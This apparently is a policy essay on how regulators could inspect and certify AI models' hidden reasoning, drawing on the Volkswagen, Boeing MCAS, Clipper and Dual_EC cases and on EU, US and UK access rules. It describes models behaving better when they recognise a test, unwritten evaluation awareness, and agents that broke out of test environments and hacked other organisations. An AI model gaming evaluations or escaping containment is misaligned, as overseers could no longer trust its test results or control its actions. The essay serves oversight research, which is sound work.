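The European Union tightened both its documentation rules and its testing. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to declare their auxiliary emission strategies, the EU's term for programmed departures from a car's normal emission control. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017), as later amended, requires an extended documentation package on these strategies. The approval authority assesses the package by a common method and keeps it for at least ten years. The authorities also compile a yearly public list of strategies they have rejected, so a manufacturer can't easily use the same justification in another country.

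The public doesn't automatically see the package. A 2018 change removed a clause that kept all packages confidential. But the European Commission's *Note on Access to Information on Emissions* argues that authorities may still withhold a package to protect trade secrets, after weighing the public interest, because it describes how the controls work and not what comes out of the exhaust.

The 2017 regulation also requires cars to meet emission limits on real roads throughout their normal life, as measured by portable equipment like the West Virginia team's. Authorities and manufacturers check customers' cars up to 100,000 kilometres or five years. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, but has since tightened the margin.

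The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) requires cars in newer approval categories to have an indicator, readable through the diagnostic socket, that shows when an auxiliary strategy is running. It also lets independent testers request enough documentation to work out whether high emissions come from a declared strategy or possibly from a defeat device. Testers who find high emissions on the road can then rule out permitted causes and investigate whatever remains unexplained.

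The office agent's supplier could similarly list every condition under which the agent's check on deletions changes or doesn't run, such as a low reasoning setting or a request that looks simple. The agent's software would log each time one of these conditions occurred, and an inspector could then compare the log with what happened to real files.

The agent is harder to test in real use than a car, though. A car emits NOx throughout a trip, so a few days of driving can expose a large gap, but the agent may rarely receive the kind of request that matters. Suppose one request in a thousand asks for a permanent deletion that nobody has approved. To observe 300 of these, an inspector would need records of about 300,000 requests. If the agent wrongly deleted nothing in those 300 cases, the inspector could be about 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests was below 1%. Planting dummy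 requests among the real ones would be much quicker, provided the agent couldn't tell them apart.

### What counts as a defeat device

The EU had banned defeat devices before the scandal, but manufacturers disputed what the ban covered. Case C-693/18 concerned a carmaker, which the court called Company X, whose software affected exhaust gas recirculation, a system that lowers NOx by sending some of the exhaust back into the engine. According to the Debrecen Sun, an expert found that the cars would have produced significantly less NOx in traffic if the system had worked as it did in the approval test. They would also have needed more frequent and expensive maintenance, because the engine would have clogged faster.

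The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-693/18* (2020) announced on 17 December that software acting on the emission controls can be a defeat device, and that a manufacturer may not install one that systematically improves the controls during approval tests. The ban applies even if the device protects the engine from ageing or clogging, or if the controls occasionally work just as well in normal driving. The court gave the same answers by order in 2021, when other cases raised identical questions.

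The office agent's supplier could probably show many real conversations in which the agent checked for approval. Under the court's approach to occasional good performance, those conversations wouldn't excuse an agent that checked far more reliably whenever it recognised a certification test.

### A flight-control function that grew

Boeing's 737 MAX failed even though it had no software that recognised when it was being tested. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots.

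The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS. If the pilots countered it, MCAS could act again a few seconds later.

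Regulators received this information in pieces. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and a safety analysis that Boeing submitted still gave the 0.6-degree limit. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA staff responsible for pilot training agreed without knowing about the extension to low speeds. Other FAA staff knew about it from test flights. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

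Congress responded in 2020 with new disclosure duties, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447* record. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, applies to large passenger aircraft even where the FAA has delegated the work. The manufacturer has to tell the FAA about:

- any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical function or changes the aircraft's path or speed, including what it is for and how it can fail
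- any handling problem that would break the rules if software didn't correct it
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results.

After the first submission, a manufacturer must still report new information or design changes that would materially alter what it told the FAA. The FAA must check at several milestones whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. The manuals must describe systems that act without a command and include instructions for the crew in case those systems malfunction. Each knowing violation can cost the manufacturer up to $1 million.

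The office agent's certificate could become outdated in the same way. Suppose a certifier approves its check while the agent can delete only temporary files, and the supplier later connects it to the client database. The check is the same, but a mistake that once wasted a few minutes could now destroy years of records. The supplier might also simplify the check so that it relies on a single field recording whether a backup exists, much as MCAS came to rely on a single sensor. A duty to report such changes would alert the certifier only if the supplier recognised that they mattered.

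### A sound cipher in a flawed chip

Volkswagen and Boeing withheld important facts from certifiers. The Clipper chip shows that inviting experts to inspect a mechanism isn't always enough either. The White House announced the chip in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and the government kept the design classified.

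To reassure the public, the government invited five outside experts to examine Skipjack in secret. That July, they reported that they saw no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut to break it, and that its strength didn't depend on keeping the cipher secret. Their report covered only the cipher and left the rest of the system for later.

The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the rest of the system. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that allowed police to recover the call's key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find, by trial and error, a false block that passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the police couldn't decrypt it, which defeated the purpose of the chip.

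The panel seems to have been right about Skipjack. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, researchers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The trouble came from treating a favourable review of the cipher as reassurance about the whole system. Experts could likewise confirm that the office agent always consults the list of people with authority, but miss that any employee can edit it.

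### Correct answers from a suspect standard

Encryption also needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

It uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out from the result which number someone used is practically impossible. The standard supplied two fixed points, P and Q, without showing how anyone had chosen them. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s and uses it twice:

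output = x(s·Q)

next secret = x(s·P)

Here x means a point's horizontal coordinate. Suppose somebody chose the points so that P = d·Q and kept the number d. From an output, that person can reconstruct the point s·Q, after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the few bits that the generator drops. Multiplying it by d gives

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P

and so reveals the next secret, and with it every later output. Without d, the same calculation is hopeless.

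Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, cryptographers at Microsoft, demonstrated this in 2007 but said they weren't accusing anyone of having kept d. Other researchers had already found that the outputs weren't perfectly random. NIST kept the method in the standard anyway, and products that used it had to adopt the published points to get government validation. In 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG and later removed it. Nobody has publicly produced d, so the case against the NSA is strong but still circumstantial.

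A known-answer test, like those FIPS 140-3 requires, couldn't have caught this, because the generator calculated exactly what the standard prescribed. The laboratory was checking products against a standard that itself contained the weakness. A public, repeatable procedure for choosing the points would have prevented most of the suspicion, because anyone could have rerun it.

The certifier of an AI model would need to know where its safety rules and training examples came from. An agent can follow its specification perfectly and still be unsafe if someone has written an exception into the specification, such as never requiring approval for requests from a particular account.

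### When nobody wrote the switch

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately and knew what it did, but an AI model could learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. This could happen, for example, if the training tasks that rewarded careful checking also happened to look artificial. In the anti-scheming study, o3 behaved better when it recognised a test, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

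A hidden mechanism would be harder to prove in an AI model than it was at Volkswagen. Investigators there could look for software with two modes and for emails explaining its purpose. A model's weights have no such labelled part, and there may be no emails. A developer asked to list every mechanism that changes the model's behaviour could honestly leave out one it had never noticed.

The evidence would therefore have to come mostly from behaviour, as it did at first in West Virginia. An inspector could give the office agent the same deletion requests with and without signs of a test, or compare its record in real offices with its test results. The inspector should expect some gap between the two, because real files are messier and real instructions vaguer than those in tests. Comparing the agent with another model doing the same work could show how much of the gap comes from the conditions,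 as the comparison with the BMW did.

The legal definition would need to change too. US emissions law describes a device that senses a condition "for the purpose of" altering the emissions controls, but a habit that a model picked up in training has no obvious purpose. The law's next criterion, whether the device makes the controls less effective in normal use, doesn't depend on purpose. A rule for AI models could use only that criterion and require the developer to justify any large difference between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use.

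Volkswagen's three felony convictions included one for conspiring to defraud the United States and its customers and one for destroying documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But a developer that doesn't know about its model's habit hasn't deceived anyone, though it might still deserve blame for failing to look. The aviation law's fines apply to knowing violations, so a similar law for AI could reward developers who avoid finding out. Regulators could counter this by requiring developers to compare test behaviour with real use and hand over the results.

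A developer that finds the difference and doesn't disclose it is acting much more like Volkswagen. In 2012, Volkswagen engineers explained how the software worked to two supervisors who had not commissioned the original version. Both supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain it.

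## Who can inspect hidden reasoning today?

Most of the tests that could show whether the office agent's check works need access that customers don't have. An inspector can count wrongful deletions with only black-box access, which means sending the model requests and seeing what a customer would see. Reading the check requires the raw chain of thought, and testing edits to it also requires a way to restart the model from the altered text. Patching the agent's internal states and confirming that the agent in the office has the weights that passed the tests both require white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal computations.

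EU law lets officials demand access to a model's hidden reasoning. In the United States and the United Kingdom, outsiders' access depends mostly on what developers agree to show.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93.

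The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission request the documentation that providers have to keep and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. That could presumably include samples of raw reasoning, although the article doesn't mention them. But the developer would pick the samples, so the Commission would depend on the developer's honesty, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency depended on Volkswagen's.

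Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to test a model itself, after consulting a board of member states. The office can do this when the documents it has aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt a test. The Commission can request access through the interface that customers' software uses, or through other technical means, "including source code".

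Source code alone would not get an inspector very far. The code that runs a language model says little about what the model has learned, which is in the weights, and Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The procedural rules do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access that the Commission may request, including:

- the model's source code and weights
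- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

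The list doesn't name chains of thought, but it probably covers them, because it is open-ended and a developer's researchers can normally read the raw text. The power to change the system's state may matter even more. On a natural reading, it would let an inspector edit the office agent's reasoning or patch its hidden states and see whether it still asked for permission.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the access, which is useful because patching every layer of a model takes many runs. It can make the provider turn off any logging that would record what the inspectors do, so that the provider can't train its next model on the test requests.

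The Commission's access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a developer could argue that the Commission doesn't need the weights if ordinary requests would answer its question. The Commission also has to specify what it wants and by when, and officials who don't know that a model has a separate probe or decoder, as ALCA does, might not think to ask for it.

### Who would do the testing

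The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a Commission figure of more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. By either count, the staff have to cover every major developer. In the anti-scheming study, about six people needed several days just to read the suspicious transcripts.

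The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, in at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object if they think an expert fails to meet the Act's criteria.

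These independence rules are sensible, but they could make it harder to use the people with the most practice. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) mentions that Apollo has worked with all the leading AI developers on pre-release tests. The rules don't automatically exclude such experts, so the Commission would have to decide whether their experience justifies the risk that they will be lenient with a former client, or with one they hope to work for again.

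### What happens after an evaluation

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's availability and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can act before opening proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

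None of this produces a certificate. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but it can reopen it if the evidence was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. A developer could truthfully tell customers that the Commission had closed its case, but that wouldn't mean the office agent's check works. The AI Act provides for certificates from outside bodies only for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, and not for general-purpose models as such.

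The Commission might also never examine a check like the office agent's, because one company losing its client records is not a systemic risk. Its AI Office would be more likely to examine the check if thousands of companies used the same model, or if a developer relied on the check to stop a model from escaping human control.

### The first cases

The best-known use of these powers so far has involved documents. In October 2026 the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

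The cases may settle how early in a model's development the Commission can inspect it. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that sources told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

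The timing of an inspection matters a great deal for hidden reasoning, because before release a developer can still retrain a model whose check turns out not to affect its actions. The developer also still has the intermediate versions, which an inspector could compare to find out when the check stopped working. If the research exemption is broad, the Commission may not be able to inspect the model until customers are using it.

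### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act states its duties in general terms. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments for the most advanced models. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others can show compliance in another way.

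The chapter mentions chains of thought but doesn't require developers to disclose them. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the measures a developer can take when it judges a risk unacceptable, along with filtering the training data and releasing a model in stages. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, includes the same measure in its sample safety framework based on the code. A developer could therefore rely on readable reasoning to reduce a risk, or choose another measure. If it does choose readable reasoning, the monitor that reads it may well be the developer's own.

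The code says more about outside evaluators. Signatories have to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators should get adequate access, which can include:

- chains of thought
- activations, the internal numbers a model produces as it works
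- logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token
- gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output
- the versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

That access would be enough for most of the tests an inspector would want to run on the office agent, but outsiders may not be entitled to all of it. Apollo Research reads the relevant passage as describing access for a developer's in-house evaluators, and wants official guidance on what outside evaluators should get. Access also depends on what is "appropriate", which the developer judges first.

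Evaluators of models already on the market have some further protection. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code's signatories must give enough evaluators free access to the most advanced versions, and may not train on the evaluators' test material without consent. Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who act in good faith and handle sensitive data responsibly. Evaluators can normally publish their results within 30 business days, though a developer can delay this if publication would increase a systemic risk.

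### The model report

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a safety and security report, which it must update as the risks change. The report covers the risks the developer found, the measures it took, how the model behaves and what outside evaluators concluded. A developer that relies on a safety mechanism inside the model's hidden reasoning to control a serious risk would have to describe the mechanism there, so a European regulator would probably first learn of it from this report.

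Such a description has the same weakness as carmakers' lists of emission control devices, because the regulator can assess only what the company reports. Martino Lena argues that the code leaves companies too much freedom over what to report. It specifies the stages at which they must give an explanation but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. The choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but someone who saw only the final score might mistake the assumption for a measurement. The office agent's developer would make a similar choice when deciding whether a question to the wrong manager counts as a successful check.

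Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where companies make such judgements. Each company would have to say what it decided at each point and why, and the AI Office could compare the answers. The proposal wouldn't set a pass mark, and Lena doesn't think regulators should try to set one while the technology is changing so fast. It would still help a future certifier, because two developers that both report a 99% success rate may have counted different things.

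### Hungary's proposal for resident teams

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would work inside AI companies. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the team would start work while developers were still building and testing their models. It would assess the risks and could slow or stop the development of a model it judged dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary promises are not enough.

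A resident team could watch a safety mechanism change during training. In the anti-scheming study, later training on coding weakened o4-mini's use of its rules, and an inspector who arrived only for the final test would have seen the weakening but not its cause. However, the team would need more experts than the AI Office employs now, and inspectors who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to share the staff's view of what is safe enough. For now the team is only a proposal and has no powers.

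### The United States

Officially, the federal government relies on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing requirement. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), the people who designed the European and British approaches said in July that whatever framework Washington chose would be just the start.

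The system has been less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. If so, there is no published test for getting a licence. The government can stop a model under export law without showing that anything is wrong with its reasoning or its safety checks.

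It is also unclear how much the government's testers can see. Access to a model could mean anything from sending it ordinary requests to having its full weights, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that the government's AI safety centre had no leader that month, while the White House was strengthening its ties to the centre.

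The government can also seek access as a customer. Apollo Research points to AI provisions in the 2026 defence budget law and suggests using them to set standard evaluations for models that the government buys for high-stakes work. A procurement rule could require suppliers to show their models' raw reasoning and would need no new regulatory power, but it would bind only companies that want the contract.

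California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new advanced model, and tell the state about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

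These laws require disclosure, and California doesn't approve a model before its developer sells it. The office agent's developer could publish an accurate account of the agent's deletion check without showing that the check has any effect. The state could penalise a false statement, but unlike the Commission, it has no power to demand a model's weights and test the statement itself. Ziosi acknowledges that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation, and presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

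That evidence could still help a certifier. Incident reports show which failures happen outside the laboratory, and published frameworks let courts and journalists compare a company's conduct with what it published. How much these reports and frameworks reveal about hidden reasoning will depend on decisions California is still making, including how detailed a framework has to be.

### The United Kingdom

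UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access. It focuses on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It argues that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack.

Agreements can give testers extensive access to a model's reasoning. When the institute tested Astra, it examined the chain of thought itself, not just the summaries that customers can request. This is probably the best public example of a government body inspecting a commercial model's hidden reasoning.

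But a developer can also decline to give access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but each time the company decided what outsiders would see.

A certificate could still be based on voluntary testing if buyers noticed which models lacked a certificate. Cautious companies might refuse to buy an office agent that no outsider had examined. Voluntary testing works less well when customers badly want a model or when several leading developers all decline testing.

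### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has since given some outsiders deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

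OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Employee-like access should in practice include raw chains of thought, since Anthropic's researchers use them. It may not include a copy of the weights, which AI companies keep even from most of their own staff. At OpenAI, access depends on the agreed scope. An assessor whose scope covers only finished models might read thousands of the office agent's chains of thought without seeing the training examples that taught it to write them.

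Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fits METR's access but not its authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas Anthropic can release the model even if METR publishes a critical report. Publication is still a real sanction, especially for a company that markets itself on safety, but a certifier must also be able to refuse certification.

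Redactions could matter more in audits of hidden reasoning than in most other audits. The most persuasive evidence may be the hardest to publish, because an excerpt that shows a safety check failing may also reveal how the developer trains its models.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

In a May 2026 post written with AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI, Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need more access than most now get. The argument starts from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A black-box evaluator who sees good behaviour can't tell whether the behaviour depends on that recognition.

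Raw chains of thought help inspectors because a model sometimes writes that it is being tested. To measure how much such remarks affected o3, Apollo and OpenAI had to edit its reasoning, which customers can't do.

But models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated without writing it down. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that puts internal states into words. It found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, about eight times the 0.8% in which the model wrote down its suspicion. In another analysis, a method that translates internal states into sentences found signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never stated it explicitly.

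In Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An inspector could do the same with the office agent. If the agent then made more unauthorised deletions, its ordinary test results would have made it look safer than it was.

Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum:

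- the raw chain of thought
- the model's activations
- versions with weaker safety restrictions
- permission to train a copy of the model further
- the tools the developer uses on its own models to suppress awareness of testing.

It also proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. A regulator could apply this rule without knowing which technique will matter next year. But a developer that does little internal testing would have to give outsiders very little access, so the rule also needs a minimum standard, which Apollo's list would provide.

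Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in the outcome, and parts of its case go further than the evidence. It says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. But in the o3 experiment, written recognition of being tested could explain only part of the improvement, and the figures for unwritten recognition depend on probes and translations that can be wrong, as ALCA's decoder sometimes was.

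Suppressing an internal pattern can also disturb other parts of a model's work, so an inspector would need to suppress unrelated patterns for comparison, as in the patching experiments.

The main point still holds despite these objections, because nobody can establish from the outside alone that the check determines what the agent does. Two months after Apollo's post, the Commission's new rules allowed its own inspectors almost everything on Apollo's list. Under these rules, private evaluators get that access only if the Commission appoints them.

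### Powers compared

Only the European Commission and the US government can legally keep a model from customers, and neither has to examine the model's reasoning first.

| Who | Legal basis | What they can see | What they may publish | Can they refuse approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and its appointed experts | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Documents, source code, weights and internal state, and probably raw reasoning | Findings, with business secrets protected | It doesn't approve models, but can keep one off the market |
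| Outside evaluators under the EU code | A voluntary code the developer has signed | Possibly chains of thought and activations, where appropriate | Results on released models, normally within 30 business days | No |
| US federal testers | Executive order of June 2026, voluntary | Models up to 30 days before release, to an undisclosed depth | Undisclosed | Not under the order, but the government has used export controls |
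| State of California | SB 53 | Developers' safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Developers publish the frameworks and model reports themselves | No |
| UK AISI | Agreement with each developer | Whatever the developer allows, including chains of thought for Astra | It has published findings on Astra | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic | Roughly what employees can see | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | No |
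| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements with OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Their own reports, subject to redactions and requests for delay | No |

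## How can reasoning be inspected without exposing secrets?

Suppose the office agent has deleted a client's file and an inspector asks to see its reasoning. The log might contain part of an email about the client's unpaid bills, the exact text of the developer's deletion rule, and the steps the model took to work out who had authority. The email is private, and the client has no contract with the developer. The rule and the steps are know-how that a rival could use to train a copy. At a company that sells chemicals, the log might also contain instructions that nobody should publish.

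The risk of copying grows with the number of logs. The copying that Anthropic complained of involved millions of exchanges, whereas an inspector might need a few thousand, which would still be useful to a competitor, but much less so. But a single leaked log can breach a client's privacy, so an arrangement that satisfies the developer may not protect the client.

### What Article 78 protects

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* binds everyone who helps apply the Act, including the European Commission, national authorities and the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems. They must protect both trade secrets, including source code, and the "effective implementation" of the Act, especially its inspections and audits. The article doesn't rank one above the other. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers, and they must keep it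 secure and delete it once they no longer need it. An inspector who wanted to keep this year's logs to compare with next year's model would have to justify doing so.

National authorities and private certifiers also get different access. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the national authorities that oversee high-risk systems full access to documentation and training data, remotely where appropriate. They can get source code only if they give reasons, need it to judge compliance, and have found other checks insufficient. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, points out that private certifiers can't demand source code at all, although an early draft of the Act would have let them. They can see relevant parameters instead. In a language model the parameters are the weights, so the lack of source code may matter less than it seems.

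In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the lawyer Gauci argues that Article 78 favours companies. Authorities must show that they strictly need the data, a standard the Act doesn't define, while a company can often cause delay just by calling something a trade secret. Article 78 also has no procedure for settling disputes over these claims. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If they failed, the authority would automatically get access to the material in a secure setting.

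Gauci is right that the standard is vague. A developer could argue for months about whether an inspector needs 5,000 chains of thought or 50. But Article 78 limits what information authorities may request and how they may use it. It doesn't let companies decide what to withhold. Söderlund reads the Act as requiring companies to disclose information to authorities whatever protection they claim, a requirement that EU trade secrets law permits in the public interest.

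Gauci also wrote before the Commission's 2026 procedural rules, which let the Commission specify how a developer must provide access. According to the Future of Life Institute, the rules also cover the protection of confidential information. They apply only to the Commission's own work on general-purpose models, so the criticism is stronger where national authorities are in charge.

### Full access for a few

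The legal scholar Frank Pasquale coined the term "qualified transparency" for an arrangement in which an expert body sees everything relevant but must keep it secret, while the public sees less. Söderlund argues that the AI Act puts this idea into practice. For the arrangement to work, the body needs technical and legal expertise, independence, and the power to impose penalties.

The office agent's certifier could read raw chains of thought and publish how many it read, how it chose them and how often the check failed, but none of the text. Buyers would learn much more than they do from a certificate alone, and rivals would get nothing they could train on.

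However, the public then has to trust the body that saw the evidence. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Google had manipulated search results to favour its own services. According to Söderlund, who takes the example from Pasquale, the agency closed the case soon after a recommendation to sue and published only a short statement. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Outsiders couldn't tell from the American statement whether the agency had found weaker evidence or given in to pressure. A certifier could reduce this problem by letting a second expert body, bound by the same secrecy, re-examine a random sample of its decisions.

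### The €10 phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, deals with a company that cited a trade secret when a woman asked for an explanation of her automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the assessment, by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

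EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information, but the agency said that because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, even though it had provided no further information. CK went back to court. The information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract.

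A court-appointed expert concluded that CK needed to see the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. But that list would contain other people's data, which created a new problem.

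The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", in a form CK could understand. Giving her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency might meet the requirement by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

If the agency believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it had to give the material to the authority or the court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much CK could see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

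Under this ruling, people affected by an AI model's decision probably have no right to its raw chain of thought, which resembles the step-by-step description that the court found inadequate. Telling them what would have changed the result would be more informative. An inspector could find that out with editing tests and might report, for example, that the agent would have kept the file if it had read in its notes that there was no backup. The words "actually applied" also matter, because a developer that only summarised the chain of thought might be describing reasoning that had no effect on the decision.

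The right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, so it would rarely apply to deleted office files. But the court's procedure would suit any secret log, because it prevents developers from judging their own claims of secrecy. The procedure can be slow, though, as more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the Court of Justice's judgment. A log kept for a few months would have disappeared long before then.

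### The traders' source code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed giving itself access to trading firms' source code without a subpoena, but later dropped the plan. It had good reason to be interested in their software, since a coding error in 2012 had cost the securities firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) proposed that firms trading by algorithm keep their source code in a repository, with a record of who changed it, when and why. Officials could have inspected the code without a subpoena. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo complained in a statement that they could look at it "at any time for any reason".

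Many firms feared that hackers would steal the code from government servers. Some said officials wouldn't understand it. Several pointed out that code alone can't explain a bad trade, because the cause may be the market data or settings the program was using at the time. Log files could help show what those were.

Under the revised plan in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), officials could obtain code only through a subpoena or "special call" that the commission itself had approved. They could then read it on the firm's premises or on computers without a network connection. Firms would have to keep their code, records of changes and log files for five years.

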